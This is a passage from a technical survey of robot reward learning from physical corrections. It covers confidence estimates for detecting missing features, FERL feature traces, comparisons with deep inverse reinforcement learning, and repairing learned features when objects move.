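new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(demonstration | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β)

They used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, for a total of 171 combinations.

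Including β solves the problem with Bayes' rule described earlier, where the robot could become certain of one bad explanation because the others were even worse. When β is very low, all trajectories are almost equally probable, whatever the weights are. Combinations of weights with a very low β therefore represent the possibility that none of the robot's weights explains the demonstration.

For example, a robot may consider only two explanations, that the person cares about height or that they care about the laptop. It knows of four routes:

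| | Cost if only height matters | Cost if only the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low route | 0 | 2 |
| Middle route | 1 | 1 |
| High route | 2 | 0 |
| Wide detour around the person | 2 | 3 |

The robot allows β to be either 0 or 2 and initially considers all four combinations equally probable. After one demonstration, its beliefs are:

| | Person shows the low route | Person shows the wide detour |
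|---|---|---|
| Height matters, β = 2 | 62% | 3% |
| Laptop matters, β = 2 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Either one, β = 0 | 37% | 97% |

If the robot had fixed β at 2, the detour would have led it to assign an 88 percent probability to the person caring about height. With the joint belief, it assigns almost all the probability to β = 0, and the two explanations remain nearly equally probable.

The researchers tried this with 12 people, who guided a JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's only features were speed, table and laptop. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations individually gave the right weights with high confidence. The most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own body, the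 robot's confidence was low for all weights, because it had no feature for that distance. Combining the 12 demonstrations made low confidence even more probable.

### When a known feature stands in for the missing one

The method failed in some cases when people started the same task from a different position. They were again trying to keep the cup away from their body, but some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and their demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the laptop explanation still gained some probability, but with less confidence than when people had meant to avoid the laptop.

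Bobu and colleagues consider the robot's inference reasonable in both cases. If avoiding the laptop also keeps the cup away from the person, the robot does the task well enough, though for the wrong reason. As with the wall feature in the earlier example, this works only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. The weights might fail once one of them moves, and the robot's high confidence would not reflect that risk.

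Corrections have the same weakness, because the method can determine whether a push was an efficient way to change the arm's height but not why the person wanted to change it. For example, someone may push the arm straight down because it blocks their view of the television. The push wastes no effort, so β is high and the robot increases the weight it gives to height.

### When people demonstrate a known feature badly

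A demonstration can also look unexplained even when the robot has the right feature. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The path that minimizes total distance from the table drops at once and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural. The robot couldn't clearly identify the weights from a single such demonstration, but with all 12 it identified the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

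The robot was arguably right to be unsure, because its feature did not quite match what people mean by keeping a cup close to the table. Low confidence shows that the input does not fit the robot's model, but not which part of the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose their actions.

That assumption is doubtful. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, a co-author of both papers, described the noisily rational model as useful but wrong. A low β may therefore mean that the person is tired, the arm is awkward to move, or the feature list is incomplete, and each calls for a different response.

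### Why richer cost models hide the problem

A more flexible cost function can express more preferences, but it also makes a missing preference harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues (2020) call this a fundamental problem, because a flexible enough cost function will nearly always have some weights that fit a single demonstration or push. The robot may then treat the remaining mismatch as ordinary human error.

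The formula for β shows how this happens with corrections. Because u* has to reproduce the change in every feature's total, each additional feature places another condition on it. With seven independent features and seven joint torques, generally no other push close to the person's actual one would meet all the conditions. The wasted effort would then be zero and β would be infinite, however strange the push was.

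Estimating β separately for each feature avoids this, but with enough features, one of them can seem to explain any push. Suppose pushes again lie in a plane, and each feature responds to pushes along one line in that plane. With a single feature, only 11 percent of directions lie within 10 degrees of its line. With nine evenly spaced features, every direction lies within 10 degrees of some line. Any push of size 1 would then have a β of at least 33 for one of the features, so that feature would seem to explain it.

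As a remedy, Bobu and colleagues suggest more, and more varied, input. A wrong explanation may fit one demonstration, but it is less likely to fit many that start in different places and pass different objects. It is still an open question how much data would be enough, and people give a robot only a few corrections.

Another approach is to count how many corrections a person has made. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended directional corrections to safety constraints, which rule out certain motions instead of giving them a higher cost. As before, the constraint is a weighted sum of features, and with r weights each correction removes at least a fraction 1/r of the region of possible weights.

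The researchers assume that the acceptable weights fill at least a small ball of radius ρ. Once the remaining region is smaller than that ball, it cannot contain them all. If the person is still correcting the robot at that point, the original region did not contain them all either, and the robot declares its model misspecified. When ρ = 0.1 and each weight ranges over an interval of length 4, this takes at most nine corrections with two weights and at most 76 with five.

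This test doesn't require any individual push to look inefficient, so it could in principle detect the person who keeps pushing the arm straight down for a reason the robot's features don't capture. But it is slow, and it depends on people's corrections pointing in the right direction on average. If they don't, the robot may treat the person's mistakes as a problem with its features.

### What to do when confidence is low

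Bobu and colleagues (2020) suggest that the robot's response should depend on the situation. If a person and a robot are carrying something together, the robot could stop and ask for clarification whenever the most probable β is below a threshold for every choice of weights. If the robot is doing a familiar task on its own near a person, it could dismiss the correction and carry on. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) recommends asking when a misunderstanding could be critical, and dismissing unexplained input when the robot only needs to accommodate preferences where it can. In the experiments, the robot took a middle course and learned less as its confidence fell.

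Ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong weights, but it doesn't protect the person. If someone pushes the arm away because it is too close to their face, a robot that ignores the push behaves as it would under impedance control, and the person has to keep holding the arm away.

A robot can also hand over control. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied a simulated arm that people steered with a keyboard. The robot guessed the person's goal and blended its own movements with theirs, giving the person's commands a share of

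min(1, 1/β)

At a β of 4, the person has a quarter of the control, and at 1 or below they have all of it. In a test, the person's path led to a goal that wasn't one of the robot's two known goals. The robot's belief in one of those two quickly rose to almost 100 percent, because the other fitted the path even worse. Its confidence in both stayed low, so the person kept full control. A robot that relied on belief alone would have steered them to the wrong place.

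In a study with 11 people, this method took less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005) than standard blending when the robot didn't know the goal or skill. When the robot did know the goal, the method was no worse within a margin the researchers had defined. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correction study's lack of a significant difference. Zurek and colleagues caution that a very clumsy person pursuing a known goal could still look like someone pursuing a new goal.

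Handing over control is easier with a keyboard than with a push, because a person using a keyboard is already steering the whole motion. Someone who nudges a moving arm may not want to guide it for the rest of the task, so a question might be less work for them if the robot asks about the right thing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports a test of such questions with 12 people and a real Franka arm. The robot estimated a separate β for each feature from how much the feature's total varied between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It could then name the feature it was unsure about and request new demonstrations.

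The researchers made sure that any feature the robot named was the right one, so that they could test the wording separately from the detection. New demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. They made the reward worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without an explanation, and by 0.016 when it only showed people what it had learned. So people did not reliably work out from watching the robot what was wrong.

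A robot can't identify which feature is missing, so it can only report that the features it has don't explain the correction. Bobu suggests that the robot could then switch to a more flexible cost model, which needs more data and computation, or ask the person to help it add the missing feature.

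## Teaching the robot a new feature by guiding its arm

Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop usually knows what worried them, even if the robot has no feature for it. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a method from Bobu and colleagues (2021), uses that knowledge. When the robot has too little confidence that its existing features explain a push, it pauses and asks the person to teach it the missing feature by guiding its arm. It then adds the feature to its list and returns to the push. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features.

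### Feature traces

Few people could reliably teach a feature in the most direct way, which is to give its numerical value φ(s) in a great many states s. Each state is an arrangement of the arm and the objects around it at one moment.

FERL instead uses feature traces, in which a person guides the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach a laptop feature, they place the gripper directly above the laptop and lead it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They do this in several directions and from several heights, because repeating the same trace would teach the robot nothing new. To teach the angle of a cup, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.

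The method assumes that the feature never gets stronger along a trace, and that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Starting and ending at those extremes isn't always possible. For example, someone may object strongly to the gripper passing over either of two vases, and mildly to it passing between them. A trace that begins between the vases starts partway down the feature's range, so the person can give its starting value as a percentage. If they give 60 percent, the training procedure adds 40 percent of the range to that starting value before comparing it with the starting values of other traces.

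### Training on pairs of states

A trace of 39 states, the average length in the 2021 experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs of states. The earlier state in each pair should have the higher feature value. Ten traces of this length give 7,410 such pairs. They also give 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of ending states, and the two states in each of these 90 pairs should have equal feature values.

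The feature itself is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It reads a state and outputs a number that is never negative. During training, the difference between two outputs determines how probable it is that state s has a higher value than state s′:

P(s > s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

This is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options, applied to feature values. Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss with one part for each kind of pair:

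L = −Σ log P(s > s′) − λ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs, with s as the earlier state. It is large when the network ranks later states above earlier ones. The second sum runs over the matched pairs and is smallest when the network gives both states the same value. The number λ sets how much the matched pairs count. For a single pair, the loss before multiplying by λ is:

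| φ(s) − φ(s′) | Loss if s came earlier in the trace | Loss if the values should match |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.25 |

Without the matched pairs, the network could learn a different scale for each trace. It might give a start just above the laptop a value of 0.9 and a start higher up a value of 0.5, although the person considers both to be directly over the laptop. Even with the matched pairs, training could end with very different values for the starts, because the ordered pairs outnumber the matched ones by about 82 to 1. Bobu and colleagues (2022) therefore used each matched pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the 90 pairs roughly the influence of 4,500.

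The pairs fix the order of the states along a trace but not how quickly the feature declines. A feature could weaken steadily with distance from the laptop, or stay high for 20 centimetres and then drop, and still rank every pair correctly. The rate of decline depends on the network and the other traces as well as on the person. This matters when the planner trades extra height against a few more centimetres of distance.

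After training, the robot rescales the feature so that its weight is comparable with the others.

### Returning to the original push

The new feature starts with a weight of zero. The robot then applies the one-feature-at-a-time rule to the push that triggered the question. The new feature is now usually the one whose total changed most.

In the earlier example, an arm passed 0.3 metres from a person who wanted it at least 0.5 metres away. Suppose the robot has used the person's traces to learn a feature that is 1 at their body and falls evenly to 0 at 0.5 metres. Each of the ten points on the original path has a value of 0.4, for a total of 4.0. The push moved all ten points to 0.5 metres, so the total fell to zero. With α = 0.5, the weight on the new feature becomes 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0. The same push lowered the height total by only 1.0, so the weight on height doesn't change. The robot's next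 plan therefore curves away from the person.

In the 2022 implementation, the robot asks for traces when its confidence is below 0.1. After learning the feature, it returns to where it was before the teaching began and continues with a new plan. The method assumes that a person who has just stepped in knows which aspect of the motion they meant to correct. It also depends on the robot detecting that a feature is missing, so the robot would never ask for traces from the person who pushes its arm straight down because the arm blocks the television.

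### Learning the whole reward from demonstrations

A robot could instead ask for full demonstrations and use a neural network to learn the entire reward from the raw state, without separate features. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with this approach, called deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL).

Its starting point is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which treats a person's behaviour as a probability distribution over trajectories. The method uses the distribution with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions to what the demonstrations show. The resulting formula is the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced with a neural network.

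Training compares how often the demonstrations pass through each state with how often the robot would under its current reward. It raises the reward of states that the demonstrations visit more often and lowers the reward of states that the robot would visit more often. A seven-joint arm has too many possible trajectories to compute these frequencies exactly, so Bobu and colleagues planned a trajectory between the start and goal of each demonstration, compared it with the demonstration, and repeated this 50 times as the reward improved.

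A network can learn preferences that no weighted sum of the given features can express. In one of Wulfmeier and colleagues' simulated grids, each cell was red or blue, and the reward was positive only where exactly four of the nine cells in a neighbourhood were blue. Their network reconstructed this reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, while the linear version failed. The network needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy when it worked from the raw map instead of prepared features. Even 128 demonstrations would be far too many to ask of someone who wants a robot to carry a cup differently.

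### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward. A constant reward makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person does. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, does not change which behaviour is best. These two ambiguities always remain, but a robot can largely ignore them. The third is more serious, because two rewards may have the same best behaviour in the situations the robot has seen but different best behaviours elsewhere.

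Suppose every demonstration takes the cup around the left side of a laptop. The person may want to protect the laptop, or they may dislike the right half of the table. Bobu and colleagues (2022) add that the person might have kept the cup upright each time, or like curved paths. A flexible network can represent all of these explanations, and a few good demonstrations don't rule many of them out.

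In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) present the maximum-entropy principle as a response to this ambiguity. The principle selects one distribution over trajectories, but networks that produce nearly the same distribution for the demonstrated starts and goals can still assign very different rewards to states far from those trajectories.

How much this matters depends on what the robot is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that only has to imitate someone doesn't need their true preferences, provided the inferred ones help it imitate. A household robot needs more, because it will have to carry cups between places nobody demonstrated. Amin and Singh show that observing the same person in well-chosen environments can remove the third kind of ambiguity, but this would require still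 more demonstrations.

Feature traces supply information that good demonstrations leave out. A trace starts in the space above the laptop, which a person demonstrating the task avoids. A demonstration also reflects everything the person cares about, so the network has to learn both what matters and how much. A trace covers only one feature and shows which states have more of it.

### Teaching six features

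Bobu and colleagues first tested whether someone who knew the algorithm could teach good features on a JACO arm. The raw state consisted of the three-dimensional positions of seven joints and two objects, 27 numbers in all. For the cup angle, the network took the gripper's orientation as input instead.

| Feature | When it is strong | How the traces ran |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Gripper far above the table | From high up down to the table |
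| Cup angle | Cup far from upright | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Gripper within 0.3 metres of the laptop, measured horizontally | From above the laptop outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, but with the laptop in a new place for the test | The same, with the laptop in various places |
| Person | Gripper close to the person, particularly in front of them | Away from the person, further to the front than to the sides |
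| Between objects | Gripper over either of two objects or, less strongly, between them | Several kinds, some with stated percentages |

The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces and compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They measured the squared error relative to that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 meant the network had learned nothing useful.

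With all the traces, the errors were far below that level (F(1,113) = 372, p < 0.0001). The errors fell as the number of traces grew, and the results depended less on which traces the network received. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature involving a pair of objects was the hardest, and with ten traces the network learned only its rough shape. The network learned the finer structure when the researchers reduced the input to nine numbers, the positions of the gripper and the two objects.

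In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) taught the table, laptop and person features to another arm, a UR5e. They recorded traces on the physical arm and on a virtual copy seen through a headset, then trained on ten traces at a time. The physical and virtual traces gave comparable errors, though the laptop feature was more accurate when taught in the headset, where a translucent column marked the space above the laptop.

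Ngui and colleagues used a virtual arm partly for safety, because a trace has to begin where the person least wants the robot to be, which may be directly in front of their face. The researchers recorded all the traces themselves, so their results are evidence that the method is accurate on a second robot, but not that it is easy to use.

### When the network learns the wrong cue

Like a push, a trace changes more than the person intends. As the person leads the gripper away from the laptop, the elbow moves and the wrist turns. If the wrist turns similarly in every trace, the network can rank all the states correctly from the wrist's angle alone.

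Bobu and colleagues had this problem when they trained on positions and orientations together. The fullest description of the state had 97 numbers, including the joint angles and the orientation of every joint, and networks trained on it often learned accidental patterns. The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and nine for the gripper's orientation, but the features for the person and the moved laptop were still much worse than those trained on positions alone. For the main tests, they therefore chose in advance whether to train each feature on positions or orientations.

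A robot in a home would not have that help. The 2022 paper tests a way for the robot to choose the input automatically. Using half the traces, the robot briefly trains one network on positions and another on orientations, then keeps the type of input whose network better predicts the order of states in the other half. This picked the right input about 85 percent of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. The robot could also ask the person, who is more likely to know whether they care about where the cup is or how it is tilted.

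Even with the right type of input, it can be unclear which object a feature depends on. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that when a cup stood beside the laptop, none of their networks could learn from traces made by moving the robot which of the two objects to avoid.

### Three tasks with one missing feature

The next experiments tested whether a learned feature leads to a better reward. In each task, the robot started with two features and lacked a third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one of the known features. It gave no weight to the other known feature, the cup's angle, which the robot had to learn to ignore.

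| Task | Known feature that mattered | Known feature that didn't | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop missing | Table | Cup angle | Laptop |
| Table missing | Laptop | Cup angle | Table |
| Person missing | Table | Cup angle | Person |

FERL learned from traces of the missing feature and from pushes. Deep IRL learned from demonstrations, and the researchers also gave its network the known features. They tried to make the demonstrations informative by varying the starts and goals, and by focusing some demonstrations on the missing feature, some on the known one and some on both.

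To balance the data, the researchers gave deep IRL as many demonstrations as FERL had traces. According to the 2021 paper, a demonstration averaged 61 states and a trace 39, though the 2022 paper gives 31 for traces. With ten of each, deep IRL had 610 states and FERL at most 390. The comparison is fair in the amount of recorded motion, but FERL was also told that each trace concerned a single feature, while deep IRL had to infer what the demonstrations had in common from the demonstrations alone.

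The researchers rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 before measuring its error, since rescaling doesn't affect behaviour. FERL's reward was closer to the true one than deep IRL's for every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). The choice of method accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in error not explained by the task or amount of data. FERL improved steadily with more traces, but deep IRL showed no such trend with up to ten demonstrations, and its results depended more on which demonstrations it received (p = 0.025).

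The difference in the robot's motion was much smaller. For each task, the researchers planned motions between 100 random pairs of starts and goals and scored them with the true reward. FERL's motions were better (p = 0.0001), but the choice of method accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in the scores. The difference may have been small because many starts and goals were well away from the laptop or the person, so even a poor reward led to an acceptable path. A more accurate reward across the whole workspace is still valuable, because the robot may later have to pass through any part of it. However, these results compare FERL with only one other method, and in a later comparison a reward learned without any given features did better.

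### Teaching by people new to the method

Twelve people then taught features to a simulated JACO arm by dragging it with a mouse. Bobu and colleagues had planned to use the real robot, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to run the study online. Eleven of the participants were men, and all 12 were between 18 and 30 and had technical backgrounds.

Participants first watched a video, read a manual and practised on a simple feature, the gripper's distance from a person. They saw what the network had learned from their ten practice traces, and the researchers explained how they could have done better. They then gave ten traces each for the table, laptop and person features, and saw the results only after finishing all three.

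The participants' features were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), but with only 12 participants, this is weak evidence that the two groups taught equally well. Bobu and colleagues expect non-experts to teach somewhat lower-quality features.

In the questionnaire, participants generally reported that they could think of useful traces and that the robot had learned the right feature. The evidence that they found the teaching intuitive was weaker. Several blamed the mouse; one wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult". Participants whose features were better than average on all three tasks were more certain, before they saw the results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). A person's sense of how the teaching went may therefore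 help a robot decide whether to rely on a new feature.

The researchers next used the participants' features in the three tasks with a missing feature. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those from deep IRL (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations recorded on the real arm. But experts also provided the pushes that set the weights. No participant went through the whole process of correcting the robot, answering its request for traces and seeing how its motion changed.

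### Teaching every feature from scratch

The 2022 paper also covers a robot that starts with an empty feature list. The person teaches each feature with ten traces and then gives a few full demonstrations, from which the robot learns the weights. In these experiments, demonstrations averaged 64 states and traces averaged 31, so deep IRL again had more recorded motion.

| Features in the true reward | Data for FERL | Data for deep IRL |
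|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (374 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| Table and laptop | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (748 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

When an expert taught the features, FERL's rewards were more accurate overall than deep IRL's (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). When only the table mattered, deep IRL learned a good reward, and its motions were about as good as FERL's. With two or three features, it learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but didn't balance the features well. FERL's motions were significantly better in those cases, although the choice of method again explained little of the variation in their scores (about 1.4 percent).

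FERL was not reliably more accurate than deep IRL when it used the features that the 12 participants had taught. Each of these features contained errors, and the reward now depended on up to three of them, whereas in the earlier tasks the robot had combined one participant's feature with accurate ones. Bobu and colleagues caution that the comparison favoured deep IRL, which again had expert demonstrations from the real arm, and they expect FERL to do better when people can guide the arm by hand. So far, the evidence supports having non-experts add one missing feature to a good list, but not build the whole list.

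### Preferences without an obvious trace

The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. In a home, a person would have to work out what bothered them about the robot's motion, then find a movement that isolates it. This is fairly easy for distance from a laptop but much harder for something as abstract as comfort, which may depend on the arm's speed, its distance and whether the person can see it coming. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know how to teach such a feature.

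Other features are clear but awkward to teach with this method. A strict limit, such as never crossing the edge of the table, is either broken or not, so it doesn't weaken gradually along a trace. Slowing down near objects may also be hard to show well. The networks in these experiments take as input only positions or orientations at a single moment, which contain no information about speed.

The robot could reduce the teacher's work by training several networks on the same traces and asking for new traces that start where the networks disagree. Bobu and colleagues propose this for future work, along with a way to reject bad features, since a wrong feature can make the learned reward worse. The robot could show the person what it has learned and let them decide whether to keep it. It could also check whether its confidence in the original push rises once it has the new feature. But a feature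 based on the wrong cue might pass that check, because the laptop, the cup and the person would all be in the same places as during the push.

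## Learned features that fail in new scenes

A robot can have a feature for a laptop and still carry coffee over the laptop once someone moves it. The feature's network takes the positions of the arm and the objects as input. But if the laptop stayed in one place while the person gave the feature traces, the network could fit them without using the laptop's coordinates, and it may have learned to avoid part of the table instead. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this problem from a missing feature.

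The robot's confidence is low in both cases. No weight on the old feature can make the arm avoid the laptop's new position, so the robot cannot explain a push away from it. FERL would collect traces from the person and add a new feature, although the robot already has most of what it needs.

### Why adding a feature each time causes trouble

Suppose the laptop moves three times after the original lesson, and the person gives ten new traces each time. The robot then has four laptop features, each tied to one place on the table, and the person has given 40 traces to teach a single preference. The robot keeps avoiding the three places that are now empty unless the person pushes the arm back over each of them to lower those features' weights.

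Every extra feature is another possible wrong explanation for a later push. In a simulated reaching task, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs to the reward model. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports a similar decline over five successive spoken-style corrections for a method that could only add features, as it accumulated spurious ones.

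Ordinary testing can miss a false correlation. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes a simulated robot that learned from comparisons between motions how to feed a person. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the signed gap between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the actual distance did. The learned reward predicted the preferred motion in 97.6 percent of new comparisons. But the signed gap keeps falling, below zero, once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot that optimised this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the head. It succeeded in about 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward.

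### Testing the old features where the laptop used to be

Lourenço and colleagues check whether an existing feature would explain the push if the laptop had never moved. When confidence in a push is low, the robot takes these steps:

1. It measures how far the laptop has moved: Δ = old position − new position.
2. It shifts the planned trajectory ξR and the deformed trajectory ξH by Δ, so that both pass the laptop's old position.
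3. It computes each feature's total along the two shifted trajectories.
4. For each feature, it finds the smallest push u* that would have produced the same change in the total there.
5. It computes a new confidence, β_Δ, from the wasted effort, using the same formula as for β.

If β_Δ is high, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the laptop and repairs the feature. If β_Δ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it. The robot then recomputes its ordinary confidence in the original push and updates the weights, so the person doesn't have to push again. The method assumes each push is meant to correct only one feature.

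The researchers tested this on a simulated JACO arm with one feature for a laptop and one for a vase. The robot had no information about which feature belonged to which object. First, the person pushed the arm farther from the vase, which had not moved. The vase feature explained the push, so the robot raised that feature's weight. The researchers then moved the laptop, and the person pushed the arm away from the laptop's new position.

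| Feature total | Planned trajectory | Deformed trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop feature, actual path | 0 | 0 |
| Vase feature, actual path | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop feature, shifted path | 20.13 | 18.6 |
| Vase feature, shifted path | 0 | 0 |

On the actual path, the push changed neither the laptop total nor the vase total, so all the effort looked wasted. On the shifted path, it lowered the laptop total, and the person's push was the smallest one with that effect. The laptop feature therefore explained the push, and the vase feature did not.

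This shows that the procedure can work, but the case was easy because the vase was far from all four trajectories. The researchers worked through only this scenario and did not measure how often the diagnosis is right. The designers also have to choose the threshold between low and high confidence.

Gentle pushes could also be a problem, because they waste little effort and so can look well explained. If someone nudged the arm away from the laptop's new position, the robot might skip the diagnosis. It would also learn nothing from the push, because no feature total changed.

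### Moving the feature with the object

To repair the feature, the robot reuses the values it learned around the laptop's old position. If p is the gripper's position, the repair amounts to

φ_new(p) = φ_old(p + Δ)

If the laptop has moved 40 centimetres to the right, the robot gives each point the value it had learned for the point 40 centimetres further left. The feature's input also includes the arm's joints, and the robot cannot slide its whole arm sideways because the base is fixed. It finds a matching posture using inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at a chosen point. Lourenço and colleagues call this data augmentation because it extends the feature to states the person never taught. The repaired feature replaces the old one, so the list of features doesn't grow.

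Δ describes only changes in position. A feature that is stronger in front of a person than beside them should rotate when the person turns their chair, but Δ would be zero if the chair stayed in the same place.

The same test could apply to objects that were absent during teaching. If a second laptop appears, the robot can keep the original feature and add a shifted copy. If a mobile phone appears, the robot can check whether the feature for any known object explains a push near it. It might then treat the phone like a laptop. The researchers propose these extensions but leave a fuller study for later.

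*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose of a person's demonstrations and match each new object to a training object that serves the same purpose, without waiting for a push. If the purpose is to pack art supplies, modelling clay can be matched to a paintbrush, but a scrubber that looks like a paintbrush cannot. The robot then uses its old reward unchanged. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, *GIFT* was 7 to 20 percent better than the next best method at predicting which of two motions a person would prefer.

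Neither approach fully solves the problem of two objects that stood close together during teaching. If the vase had been beside the laptop, the shifted trajectories would have passed both. A push away from the laptop could also have been an efficient push away from the vase, and the robot might have updated the weights of both features.

### Moving the object instead of the arm

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato address this ambiguity while the person is teaching the feature. Their system, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), accepts both ordinary feature traces and environment edits. In an edit, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves an object until the motion is acceptable.

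Suppose the gripper is directly above a laptop, with a cup 20 centimetres to the left. The person can move either the arm or the laptop 40 centimetres to the right.

| Horizontal distance | Arm moves | Laptop moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper to laptop | 0 → 40 cm | 0 → 40 cm |
| Gripper to cup | 20 → 60 cm | 20 → 20 cm |
| Gripper to right-hand table edge | 50 → 10 cm | 50 → 50 cm |

When the arm moves and the scene becomes more acceptable, any of the three distances could be the reason. More traces in other directions would not show which one it is while both objects stay still, because the area above the laptop is also the area 20 centimetres to the right of the cup, and a network can fit every trace equally well with either description. When only the laptop moves, the gripper's position relative to the cup stays the same, so that position cannot explain why the scene became more acceptable.

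An edit can still be ambiguous. In this example, it also moves the laptop from 20 to 60 centimetres away from the cup, so the person may have wanted to separate those two objects. Edits cannot teach preferences about the robot's own speed or posture, so Ngui and colleagues present them as a complement to moving the arm.

The researchers collected both kinds of trace in extended reality, building on the headset system that Ngui and colleagues introduced in 2024. A virtual scene makes some edits much easier, such as replacing an empty cup with a full one or moving something too heavy to lift in a real kitchen.

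### The relational model and the graph model

FERRET adds information about the objects to FERL's inputs and has two ways of organising it.

The relational model describes each object separately from the gripper's point of view. The description includes the gripper's position relative to the object, its distance from the object's centre and outline, the object's type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also includes the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. The same small neural network scores every object, and the model combines the scores as

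τ log Σ exp(score / τ)

With the researchers' setting of τ = 0.5, scores of 2 for a laptop and 0 for a cup combine to about 2.01, so the highest score largely determines the result. The model then rescales the combined score to a feature value between 0 and 1. Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop to the right changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the gripper to the left. The model can therefore learn from both kinds of trace.

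The graph model represents the scene as a network of connected points, with one for the gripper and nine for each object, at its centre and eight corners. A scene with a laptop and a cup therefore has 19 points. Each connection carries the relative position of its two points. In every round of calculation, the model updates each point's description using information from the points connected to it. It then computes the feature value from the gripper's final description. Since object centres are also connected to each other, the model can in principle represent an open cup standing next to a laptop, which the relational model cannot.

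Ngui and colleagues tested two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph runs two rounds, so information can pass between objects before it reaches the gripper. But large or distant objects can dominate its inputs, and the network may use the table as a substitute for absolute position. SoftGraph limits the size of each input to prevent this, but it runs only one round, so it can process objects only in pairs.

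### One laptop, then a laptop beside a cup

The researchers compared the models with FERL in three scenarios, varying the number of traces and using five random seeds for each number. They measured the learned feature's error, how well the feature ranked positions from low to high cost, and how well it identified the high-cost area, where the feature value was at least 0.4.

In the first two scenarios, the robot had to avoid a laptop. In the second, a cup stood beside the laptop during teaching, and the laptop was somewhere else during the test.

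| | Laptop alone, arm moved | Laptop alone, laptop moved | Beside a cup, arm moved | Beside a cup, laptop moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | Learned | Small areas over the laptop only | Failed | Failed |
| Relational | Learned | Learned | Failed | Close to the true feature |
| Graph | Learned, with more traces | Area too wide | Failed | Area too wide |
| SoftGraph | Learned | Area too wide | Failed | Area too wide |

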